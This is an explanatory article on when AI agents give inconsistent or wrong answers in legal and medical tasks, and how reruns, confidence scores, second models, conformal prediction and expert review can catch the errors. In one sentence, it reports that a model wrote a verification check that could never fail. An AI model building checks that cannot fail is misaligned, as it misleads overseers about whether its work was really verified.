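Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked three models about 500 split appeals, running each question twenty times, unchanged, at temperature zero. Across runs, Claude 3.5 gave both possible answers for 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o for 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 for 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, did so for 14 of the 50 questions it received, though its temperature was fixed at 1. These percentages are out of date, but the researchers have released their questions and code, so anyone can repeat the test on a current model.

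The cases were close and o1 had summarised them with equally strong arguments for each side, so routine legal questions would presumably produce fewer changed answers.

The three models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on only 24 questions, compared with about 12 expected by chance. A company that has identified which contracts its agent handles inconsistently will therefore have to test again if it changes models. Question length did not predict instability for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5, and was only weakly linked to it for Gemini 1.5. Sending long contracts to a lawyer may be sensible for other reasons, but these results give no reason to expect that it would catch the ones an agent handles inconsistently.

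Claude 3.5 was by far the steadiest of the three models, but it wasn't the most accurate. It agreed with the court's decision 52.9% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o at 53.9%. Since there were only two possible answers, both were close to guessing, although agreement with a court that was itself divided is a harsh standard for accuracy.

### The same patient in a different tone

Medicine is well suited to testing the effect of irrelevant details, because patients describe the same symptoms in very different ways. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took 1,954 medical cases from four sources and had GPT-4o rewrite them. Some versions changed the patient's gender or removed any mention of it. For cases from two of the sources, other versions made the tone more colourful or more hesitant. Models and physicians then decided whether the patient could manage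 at home, whether they needed to see someone in person, and whether they needed a test or referral. The majority view of three physicians who had read the original text counted as the right answer, and no physician saw two versions of the same case.

On the original texts, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%, though the physicians' figure may be too high because their own votes decided which answers were right. When the tone became more colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.11 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.91. Each model answered three times and the majority answer counted, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain drops this large.

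MedGemma-27B, a model built for medicine, had the lowest accuracy on the original texts but never lost more than 3.62 points when they were rewritten. A hospital that compared models only on tidy, standard descriptions would have passed over the model that changed least. Most models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting often made this worse. If such a model decided which patients a doctor should see, emotional messages could lead it to send the doctor many patients who didn't need to come.

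A doctor might reasonably treat an emotional message as a medical sign, and rewriting can accidentally change the facts, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same after rewriting. The physicians' accuracy changed by 0.8 points on average. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 points, Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. These are averages over all four kinds of rewriting, so they can't be compared directly with the 10-point drop for colourful tone alone. The researchers concede that an unchanged yes-or-no decision doesn't prove that two versions are medically equivalent.

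All five models are old, and the results can't show how much a current model would change its answer. The comparison with physicians is worth copying, though. In the contract workflow, lawyers would judge some of the altered contracts as well as the originals, with each lawyer seeing only one version. If they also change their minds when the supplier's email sounds angry, then the tone may carry information, and a change in the agent's answer isn't necessarily a fault. (Nor is a steady answer always a good sign, since a model can stay consistent where physicians disagree.)

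### What written guidelines change

Some of the variation arises because the model has to work out the standard for itself. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when it doesn't have to. The test used telephone triage, in which a nurse decides how urgently a caller needs care. GPT-5.2 had to choose one of five levels of urgency based on the nurse's notes.

Janiszewski and colleagues compared four methods, running each ten times on the same 50 scenarios. In the simplest, the model decided on its own. In the second, it searched the web for guidance first. The third method selected one of 314 professional guidelines and gave the model its text. Their own system, ALLMTS, also selected a guideline, but the model only answered the guideline's yes-or-no questions, and a fixed rule then chose the most urgent level that had a "yes". The pass@10 and pass^10 figures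 below are calculated from their counts.

| Method | Average accuracy | pass@10 | pass^10 | Scenarios with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 65.8% | 76% | 56% | 20% |
| Web search | 70.6% | 82% | 56% | 26% |
| Guideline text supplied | 91.8% | 98% | 86% | 12% |
| Guideline questions and fixed rule | 96.6% | 100% | 94% | 6% |

Over ten runs of each of the 50 scenarios, the model alone changed its answer on ten scenarios, where it was right about half the time, and was wrong every time on another 12. Supplying the guideline cut the number of scenarios that were always wrong from 12 to one, but the number with changing answers only fell from ten to six. The fixed rule left no scenarios that were always wrong and three with changing answers. With only 50 scenarios, the difference between six and three could be chance, but the fall from 12 to one is too large for that. Web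 search raised average accuracy a little but made the answers less consistent, perhaps because different runs found different pages.

The contract company could try the same approach by turning its signing policy into an ordered list of questions, such as whether liability is unlimited and whether a later amendment removes the cap. When two runs disagree, the software can show which question received different answers. A lawyer could settle that question without reading the whole contract.

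Janiszewski and colleagues' results probably overstate the benefit. Their firm develops software for the owner of the guidelines, and the owner's staff wrote each scenario to test one guideline question. The guideline therefore determined the right answer, and a model without it had to guess some of its conventions. The system also treats anything the notes don't mention as absent, which works when the notes are complete.

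The system did much worse on cases written by other researchers. On one set of 43, its accuracy was 41%, and in more than half of its errors it reached no answer. Clinical experts judged that these cases lacked detail and that a nurse would have needed to ask another question. When the system reaches no answer, software can easily pass the case to a nurse. On a second set of 37, accuracy was 58%, but most of the errors were definite answers at the wrong level of urgency, which look the same as correct answers.

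## Detecting the individual cases an agent is likely to get wrong

To send only an agent's likely errors to an expert, the software needs a signal that it can observe before anyone knows the right answer and that tends to differ between right and wrong answers.

In the invented contract workflow, suppose a newer agent judges each of 1,000 contracts five times and the company takes the most common answer. At least three runs always agree, because the only answers are "sign" and "don't sign".

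| Runs that agree (invented) | Contracts | Most common answer right | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 700 | 96% | 28 |
| Four | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| Three | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 89.2% | 108 |

If a lawyer reads the 300 contracts on which the runs disagreed, she sees 80 of the 108 errors. In 300 contracts picked at random, she would see about 32. The other 28 errors, about a quarter, are in contracts on which the runs agreed. If agreement is the only trigger for review, she would have to read all 1,000 contracts to see those errors too.

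### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an agent judges ten contracts and gets eight right. If it states 80% confidence on all ten, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which two it got wrong. Suppose instead that it states 99% confidence on the eight it got right and 97% on the two it got wrong. It is now poorly calibrated, because its average confidence is 98.6% but it is right 80% of the time. Yet if it handed a lawyer every contract with a score below 98%, the lawyer would receive exactly the two it got wrong.

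The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bands by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. The error is 0 for the agent that always states 80%, and 0.186 for the other agent if all its scores fall in one band. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for the agent that always states 80%, which is no better than chance, and 1 for the other agent.

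If the company reads the share of agreeing runs as the probability that the agent is right, the table's expected calibration error is only 0.028, because the only gap is in the top group, where the score is 100% and the accuracy is 96%. The AUROC is 0.77. Despite the low calibration error, a quarter of the agent's errors have the highest possible score.

To choose which cases to escalate, an agent needs a confidence measure with good discrimination, meaning one that separates the cases it is likely to get wrong from those it is likely to get right. A company can correct poor calibration later by replacing each score with the success rate it observed at that score, but this can't separate two cases with the same score. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) compared several confidence measures on questions about medical images. One measure was among the best at discrimination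 on 11 of 12 models but among the worst calibrated on several. The paper recommends choosing a measure for its discrimination when setting a threshold, and for its calibration when showing the number to a clinician.

### Stated confidence

Asking an agent how sure it is takes one short extra question. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) asked GPT-6 Sol to state its confidence on 1,373 questions in the style of a medical licensing exam. The model made 237 errors and stated a confidence of at least 0.9 on 180 of them. Only about 93 answers had lower confidence, and 57 of these were wrong. Low stated confidence was therefore a strong warning, but the model made most of its errors with high confidence. Of 162 questions whose correct answer was "I don't know or cannot answer", the model chose that option for 8.6%.

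The same study tested Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no text. On the exam questions, Jev had less than half the calibration error of GPT-6 Sol (0.063 against 0.146) and slightly better discrimination (0.845 against 0.801). But accepting only the half of the answers each model was most confident in gave about 94% accuracy for both, because GPT-6 Sol made fewer errors overall. A company comparing two agents should therefore count the errors that remain after a given number of expert reviews. On a set of difficult published diagnoses, GPT-6 Sol had better discrimination than Jev (0.768 against 0.645). Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho ran each test once and call their findings preliminary.

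Calibration also varies by subject. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 100 questions from each of 20 medical specialties. Averaged over the models, the calibration error ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. A model that states 60% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an error of 0.10, but it is underconfident. An error of that size therefore doesn't imply that at least one decision in ten is confidently wrong, although Boie and colleagues interpret it that way.

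The signal can disappear where an expert would be most useful. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.51, roughly what chance would give, on a set of medical image questions that the models got right only about a fifth of the time. Irrelevant details can also weaken the signal. In *Calibrated?* (2026), mentioning that a patient was gay lowered the AUROC of OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, by about three percentage points, though GPT-5.1 did slightly better with such details than without them.

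Where the provider reveals it, software can instead read the probability that the model gave to its chosen answer, at almost no extra cost. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested this on 2,487 medical questions. The probability predicted whether an answer was correct better than stated confidence did for every model tested, but the improvement for GPT-4o was tiny. The method suits multiple-choice questions better than an agent's long report, because no single word's probability represents the whole report.

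### Agreement and semantic entropy

Comparing five runs takes about five times as much computation as a single run, but the software can stop early when the first answers agree. In a simulation in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), stopping once a consensus had formed reduced the number of answers per question from 50 to 19.8 without changing the error rate.

Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computing course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On difficult science questions with four options, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1 model's answers agreed in 77% of cases. High agreement barely reduced the risk of error, with an error rate of 48% in those cases and 52% overall. Agreement was more useful with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step, with an error rate of 28% at high agreement and 42% overall.

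Some of this agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same across orderings on only 56% of them. A company may be able to expose this kind of false agreement at no extra cost by changing the order of a contract's attachments between runs.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.85 for agreement in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, so the invented contract agent's 0.77 is fairly typical.

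Counting identical answers works for "sign" and "don't sign", but not for free text, where two runs can give the same advice in different words. Semantic entropy instead groups answers by meaning and then measures their spread. The agent answers the same question several times, and another language model usually judges which answers imply each other and so belong in the same group. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the entropy is −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …). Ten answers with one meaning give 0, a split of eight and two gives 0.50, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69.

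For a yes-or-no decision on a contract, semantic entropy ranks cases exactly as the agreement score does, so it adds nothing. It becomes useful when the agent has to explain what a liability clause means. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of clinical questions, collected ten answers per question to calculate it, and comparing their meanings takes more computation. Semantic entropy can catch claims that change in substance from one answer to the next, but an agent that repeats the same mistake in ten different wordings gets a score of 0.

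### Stable errors

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats consistently. They asked four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters factual questions, sampled 15 further answers to each, and called an error stable if every answer had the same meaning. Semantic entropy separated unstable errors from right answers well, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but for stable errors the AUROCs were 0.36 to 0.54. Most of these were below 0.5, so a stable error looked more trustworthy than a typical right answer, because right answers sometimes vary.

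Asking the model whether its own answer was true did somewhat better on stable errors, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.75. Tan and colleagues trained detectors on the model's internal activity, which reached 0.75 to 0.86 when tested on the kind of question they were trained on. These detectors need labelled answers and access to the model's internal activity, and providers of closed models don't give that access.

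If an agent has a fixed preference for a wrong answer, further runs will mostly repeat the error. For example, an agent with a 90% chance of giving the same wrong answer on each run will give it on all five runs 59% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such preferences explain the agreement on wrong answers that they observed. They estimated how strongly a model favoured each answer to a question, drew new answers at random with those probabilities, and measured how much of the agreement reappeared. The random draws reproduced nearly all of it for five open models. For GPT-4.1, they reproduced 81% to 93% on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on open mathematics problems.

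Checking whether an agent gives the same answer when a question is reworded doesn't necessarily reveal its errors. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, tested five small models on 200 medical exam questions, each asked in five styles, including formal language, plain language and an instruction to answer as a physician. The temperature was zero, so any differences came from the wording. Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, gave the same answer in all five styles on 127 questions, and 77 of those answers were wrong. Its consistent answers were right 39% of the time and its accuracy on all 200 questions was 40%, so agreement didn't help predict whether this model was right.

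Gemma 2 is a very small model and had to answer within ten tokens (pieces of words), so we shouldn't expect a current agent to have the same error rate. But Tan and colleagues found that as models grew, unstable errors became much rarer, while the number of stable errors stayed level or rose slightly. As a model improves, a growing share of its remaining errors may therefore be ones that reruns can't detect.

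Evidence on frontier models is thinner. In a small check, Ding put 48 of the science questions to three Claude models ten times each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, but 36% of those answers were wrong, compared with 42% of its answers overall. High agreement was a much better sign of accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got 20% of its high-agreement answers wrong, compared with 37% overall. Ding couldn't control the sampling temperature, and some of the questions may have faulty answer keys. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about half of Mercor's original tasks in all four attempts, which is also consistent with models repeating the same mistakes, though an agent can fail in a different way each time.

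Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found that more consistent models were more likely to repeat medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, after allowing for each model's accuracy on ordinary medical questions. They studied ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. To measure consistency, they asked each model to produce something with a certain property, such as an exam question whose right answer is "none of the above", and later to judge whether its own output had that property.

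The link between consistency and mistakes holds across models but not within a single model. After Mancoridis and Hitzig controlled for the model, its consistency on a medical concept didn't predict how often it made mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66). The result is a reason against choosing an agent because it agrees with its own work, but it doesn't help identify risky cases. Even the link across models is tentative, because the data cover only ten models and mistakes from a selected list.

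### A second model

If one model repeats a mistake, a different model may not make it. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made stable errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) examined longer answers from five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When a model's own answers agreed closely, the other models differed from it more if it was wrong than if it was right. Adding this disagreement to the usual measure of how much a model's own answers vary improved the choice of which answers to withhold.

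Larger models may share more errors. Ding found 12 science questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 got wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on six of them. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. These figures are consistent with the 9.6% because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. If GPT-4.1 was wrong on about half of the 46 questions in Ding's comparison, as it was overall, Opus gave a different answer on roughly three-quarters of the questions GPT-4.1 got wrong.

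Sending every disagreement to an expert also produces false alarms. GPT-4.1 and the three Claude models agreed on 48% to 63% of those questions, so this rule would have escalated at least 37% of them. Routine cases should produce fewer false alarms.

Running a second model once on each of the 700 unanimous contracts costs less than another full set of five runs. Suppose, in the same invented workflow, that the second model contradicts the agent on 14 of the 28 errors and on 5% of the 672 right answers. The lawyer then reads another 48 contracts and finds 14 errors, about the same proportion as among the 300 contracts on which the runs disagreed. The other 14 errors remain hidden because both models got them wrong, and when the only options are "sign" and "don't sign", two wrong answers are always the same.

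### Rules, calculations and sources

Some checks use fixed rules instead of a model's judgment. In the contract workflow, a program could flag any "sign" decision on a contract that contains the words "unlimited liability", recalculate the total price, or confirm that the clause the agent quotes appears in the document. Such checks take almost no computing power, but an expert has to write the rules and keep them up to date.

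Checks against the source documents can catch errors that agents make consistently, because repeating a wrong answer does not make it match the documents. For example, a program that subtracted the opening balance from the closing one would have caught all seven agents that reported a cash balance instead of a cash-flow movement. A check must also be able to fail. GPT-6 Astra tested whether an average lay between the lowest and highest values, which is true of every average.

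Looking up a quotation shows that the clause exists, but not that the agent has understood it or that no later amendment replaces it. No calculation can settle whether a clause is acceptable for a supplier the company badly needs. If the software uses another language model to judge whether a source supports the agent's conclusion, that model can make the same errors as the agent, like any other second opinion. How many of the 28 unanimous errors these checks would find depends on why the agent made them, so the company should test each check on contracts that lawyers have already judged.

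### From a signal to a probability

A confidence score of 0.9 rarely means a 90% chance of being right. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested 13 models of the same general kind as Jev. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, 1.71% of Jev's were wrong, compared with 12.77% of Solar Decide Flash's. Accuracy at a given score also varies by task. In Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's tests, Jev's answers at or above 0.9 were right 93.4% of the time on exam questions, 87.8% on questions about research abstracts, and 75.9% on difficult diagnoses.

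Labelled cases, meaning cases for which an expert has supplied the right answer, turn the score into a probability. The company groups past contracts by score, has lawyers check the agent's answers on a random sample from each group, and uses the share that are right to estimate how likely the agent is to be right on new contracts in that group. If the agent is right on 48 of 50 unanimous contracts, the estimate is 96%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 86% to 99%. With 480 right out of 500, the range narrows to between 94% and 97%. The company can combine signals in the same way, for instance by estimating separate rates for unanimous contracts where a second model agrees and those where it doesn't, as long as each group has enough labels.

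Calibration matters here too, because the company will weigh this probability against the cost of a review. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analyses a small model that can pass a task to a stronger one, and proves that the extra cost of the small model's decisions depends on how well calibrated its probability estimates are. The proof assumes that successive signals are independent given whether the answer will be right, which Shaikh calls an idealisation.

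Estimates of an agent's accuracy can be misleading when they are based only on escalated cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes software that learns the success rate at each level of agreement while it works, but receives the right answer only for cases it sends to an expert. If its answers to the first few cases at some level are all right, the software may stop sending such cases and never correct an estimate that was too high.

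Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately low estimate of the agent's success rate, which rises as labels accumulate. For a run of 1,000 cases, their formula gives an estimate of about 53% after 19 right answers out of 20, and about 86% after 190 out of 200. The software keeps consulting the expert until the evidence is strong. Their method assumes that the expert is always right, but lawyers make mistakes. Another way to get the missing labels is to audit a random sample of the cases that the agent decided alone.

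### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to produce a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The company scores each possible answer, for example by the number of runs that gave it. With n labelled cases and a target of 95%, it sets a cutoff that the right answers reach in at least 0.95 × (n + 1) of those cases, rounded up to a whole number. For a new case, the set contains every answer that reaches the cutoff. The agent can act if the set holds one answer, and the case goes to an expert if it holds more than one.

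The table applies this to the invented workflow. In this example, lawyers have labelled 1,000 past contracts and found the same numbers in each agreement group as before, and new contracts follow the same pattern.

| Target (invented) | Answers kept in the set | Contracts sent to a lawyer | Errors among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Those that at least two runs gave | 100 | 68 of 900 |
| 95% | Those that at least one run gave | 300 | 28 of 700 |
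| 99% | Both answers, every time | 1,000 | None left |

At 95%, conformal prediction reproduces the rule of escalating every disagreement. At 99%, it sends every contract to the lawyer, because no run gave the right answer on 28 contracts. The method shows the limits of a signal but can't improve the signal.

The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or its scores are uncalibrated, but it assumes that the new case and the labelled cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. A new version of the agent, an unfamiliar kind of supplier or a set of labels taken only from escalated contracts breaks this assumption.

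The guarantee also holds only on average across all cases. In the 95% row, sets with two answers always contain the right one, while sets with one answer contain it 96% of the time. For settlements, the share of sets containing the right answer could fall well below 95% if a higher share for renewals made up for it. The company can set a separate cutoff for each type of contract, but at a target of 95% it needs at least 19 labelled contracts of a type before the method can rule out any answer. Scoring by repeated answers also takes more computation. *Mind the Gap* collected 20 answers per clinical question, twice as many as for semantic entropy.

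## When inconsistency calls for a person and not another run

When an agent is probably wrong about a case, the remedy depends on the cause. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, which they had to answer from memory. On each of the ten hardest questions, at most one model was right, but the likely causes differed. Two questions referred to a government resolution that the models hadn't received. Another depended on a 2024 court ruling, probably too recent for their training data. One had a faulty option that read "thirty percent (10%)", and one concerned a contested doctrine about when criminal law begins to protect a human life. More runs wouldn't have helped with any of these, and for the first two, someone only needed to attach the document.

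### Slips that a vote can correct

Voting works when a question has a settled answer and the agent sometimes errs by chance. Agent B, from the invented contract workflow, has an 80% chance of judging any contract correctly on each run. If the company runs it five times and takes the majority answer, that answer has about a 94% chance of being right (20.5% for exactly three correct runs, 41.0% for four and 32.8% for five). Voting would cut the errors from 200 to about 58 per 1,000 contracts without a lawyer reading any of them.

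In tests by Xuezhi Wang and colleagues in 2023, voting across runs raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes such gains to errors that differ between runs. When runs go wrong at different steps, few of them end with the same wrong number.

The 94% figure depends on every contract being equally hard. Suppose a third invented agent, Agent C, is right on 95% of runs for 800 contracts and on 20% of runs for the other 200. Its average is also 80%. Taking the majority answer from five runs reduces the errors on the 800 easier contracts from 40 to about one. On the 200 harder ones, it increases the errors from 160 to about 188, because most of the five runs are usually wrong. The total falls only from 200 to 189.

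Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found a similar pattern in two small models that answered 198 hard science questions 64 times each. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions, respectively. Voting mainly hurts on questions where a wrong answer was already the most common one, which makes this result less alarming. Bahuguna also tested whether agreement among the first eight answers could identify the questions where voting helps. The resulting rule needed fewer runs than voting on every question but barely changed accuracy.

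Models that reason before they answer may repeat the same errors across runs more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two open models on and off and collected eight answers per question. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also made the models right more often, which left fewer questions for a majority vote over the eight answers to get wrong. On those mathematics problems, voting removed about a quarter of the errors whether or not the models reasoned. Althoubi also tried weighting the votes by various measures of confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and test reliably beat a plain majority.

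### Votes among different models

A vote among different models has the same problem. The 15 models in the Colombian study were right about 75% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right 84.3% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, although it beat the average model by about ten points. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, so a company that has tested the models on its own cases would do better to use the best one.

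Choosing models from different developers doesn't necessarily make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more shared errors among models from the same developer, but it also found more among accurate models, the ones a company would want to use.

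*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate how much the models share mistakes, because error is measured as the distance between a forecast and the outcome. Two forecasters who gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors, though neither had made a mistake.

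### When a stronger model should come first

If an agent fails because it lacks skill, a stronger model may be a cheaper remedy than an expert. (Consulting a model doesn't count as escalation here.)

In *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026), a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, did the work while a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave advice. A separate controller decided when to request advice, which it could do before a step, when work stalled, or just before delivery, up to four times per task. It based the decision on how far the task had got, whether the latest output contained an error message, and whether the advisor had already helped, but not on the cheaper model's own confidence. Those features define 24 possible situations, and the controller learned from practice tasks which ones justified the price of advice.

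| Test | Cheaper model alone | Cheaper model with advice | Stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 18.0%, $11.5 | 48.0%, $22.1 | 62.0%, $45.9 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 21.3%, $9.8 | 34.7%, $24.9 | 51.3%, $61.0 |
| Telecom customer service (τ²-bench) | 72.5%, $5.1 | 93.3%, $7.8 | 98.3%, $22.5 |

The table gives the share of tasks completed and the cost of running the test. The timing of advice mattered a great deal on the software tasks. The success rate fell from 48.0% to 28.0% when advice came about as often but at random moments. A fixed rule of asking for advice near the start and end and whenever work stalled reached 41.3%, and it did as well as the learned controller on the command-line tasks. A company without enough past tasks to train a controller could start with a fixed rule.

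Sowietzki and colleagues had a language model classify the remaining failures and checked a sample by hand. On the software tasks, the main cause of 58% of the failures with the learned controller was that the cheaper model didn't follow relevant advice it had received. An agent could ignore a lawyer's answer in the same way, so the software should check that the final decision reflects it. The tests used one pair of models from the same family and only 40 to 50 tasks each, so the best moments to ask may differ for other models or tasks.

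Shaikh studies a different arrangement, called Bayesian self-escalation, in which the smaller model can hand the whole task to a larger one while it is still writing. It keeps updating its estimated chance of success, based on how uncertain it is about each successive word, and hands over when that estimate falls below a threshold. In a small test with 257 short programming tasks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 62.3% alone and one with 7 billion solved 80.9%. Handing over 37% of the tasks, on average less than a third of the way through, raised accuracy to 74.7%. The two models together produced slightly fewer tokens than the smaller one did alone, though this count ignores the extra compute needed for each of the larger model's tokens.

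The larger model also failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one got wrong. If their failures had been unrelated, it would have failed on about 19 of them. Even a rule that handed the larger model all of the smaller model's failures, and nothing else, would have succeeded on only 83.3% of tasks.

A stronger model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many of the agent's errors it would correct. The company can find out by running the stronger model on cases its lawyers have already judged. In the invented test of 40 settlements, the agent was right on 17 and the lawyers on 34. If a stronger model were right on 33, accuracy would give the company little reason to send settlements to a lawyer. If it were right on 20, most of the gap between the agent and the lawyers would remain. Even a model as accurate as the lawyers couldn't supply facts nobody had given it, hold a licence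 or be held responsible for the decision.

### Facts that someone else holds

When the agent lacks a fact, it should go to a source that has it, which may not be an expert. In the contract workflow, the agent may not know whether the parties later amended the contract, but it can find out from the company's files. The purchasing manager knows how badly the company needs the supplier. A lawyer is the right person to ask whether a court would enforce a clause, but her guess about the supplier may be no better than the agent's.

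Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, classified 19,022 events from simulated airline and retail tasks by where the missing information could be found. In 89.1% of them, the agent could get it from records, rules or other evidence, and in 10.9% it had to come from the customer. These tasks come with tidy databases, whereas in legal or medical work, more of the missing facts may exist only in someone's memory.

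Their system separates the two situations by proposing several readings of what the customer wants and estimating the agent's next action under each. If different readings lead to different actions, it asks the customer. If the action stays uncertain even when the reading is fixed, it looks for evidence. The calculation splits the total entropy of the next action into two parts:

total uncertainty = disagreement between readings + average uncertainty within each reading

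Suppose a colleague asks the contract agent "ok to sign as is?" She may be asking about legal risk or about whether the prices match the quote. If the agent would certainly approve under one reading and certainly refuse under the other, the total uncertainty is 0.69, all of it from disagreement between the readings, and the agent should ask her which she meant. If the agent is equally likely to approve or refuse under either reading, the total is again 0.69, but all of it is uncertainty within each reading, and the agent needs more information about the contract. Simply rerunning the agent would show an even split in both cases. Li and colleagues built their system with small open models, and it completed only 28.2% of tasks on average, though this was better than the earlier methods they compared it with.

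The content of conflicting answers can also reveal why they conflict. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some runs answer Robert Borden and others Arthur Meighen, but both sets of answers mention that the office changed hands that July. The model has the facts, but the question is ambiguous. In the paper's tests, a second model read ten answers to each question and classified the cause as ambiguity, missing knowledge or both. After the questions were clarified, the answers varied much less where the second model had identified ambiguity, and about as much as before where it had identified missing knowledge.

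A company can use the same check by supplying the fact that seems to be missing, running the agent again, and seeing whether the disagreement disappears. It should try this first on cases that lawyers have already judged, because the runs could start agreeing on a wrong answer.

Letting the agent choose the source is risky. In an example from *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025), a model retrieved documents about the wrong singer and then asked the user to change the question. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can also notice that a question is ambiguous and still not ask about it.

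### Questions on which experts disagree

Experts can disagree on some questions even when they all have the necessary facts and skill. A psychiatrist may have to choose between holding a patient in hospital against his will and letting him go home, and reasonable colleagues can differ about how much weight the patient's wishes deserve. Running the agent again can't settle such a question if experts don't agree that it has a right answer.

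Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 such cases, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. They gave every case ten times to each of 12 models, at temperature 1, and once to each of 25 US physicians. They measured variation with entropy, where 0 means every answer was the same and 1 means an even split. The median across cases was 0 for 11 of the 12 models, so each of those models gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half the cases. The physicians' median was 0.855, equivalent to an 18 to 7 split. In 24 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same recommendation.

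The models' answers were also no less stable on the cases that divided the physicians most. The average correlation between a model's variation and the physicians' was −0.005, so an agreement score would not have identified these contested choices. Most of the models' written explanations mentioned values on both sides, which would show a reader that there was a choice to make, but software that recorded only the recommendation would lose that information.

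The comparison sets the variation within one model against the variation between 25 people, so it isn't quite like with like. A physician who answered the same case ten times might be as consistent as a model. When Chandak and colleagues estimated each model's priorities from its choices, they found about as much diversity among the models as among the physicians. Four models, including GPT-5.2, gave the patient's autonomy 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. A hospital that picks one of these models is therefore also picking a set of priorities, possibly without knowing it. The physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals, and the cases left little room to postpone the decision or find a third option.

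Disagreement between different models might indicate that a choice is contested, but it doesn't show whether the models differ in values or some of them are wrong. A more direct test is to have two or more experts judge the same past cases separately, then discuss the ones they disagree on. If the difference comes from an oversight, they will usually settle it. If it remains, the company can make that kind of case a reserved subject, even if the agent's answers are stable.

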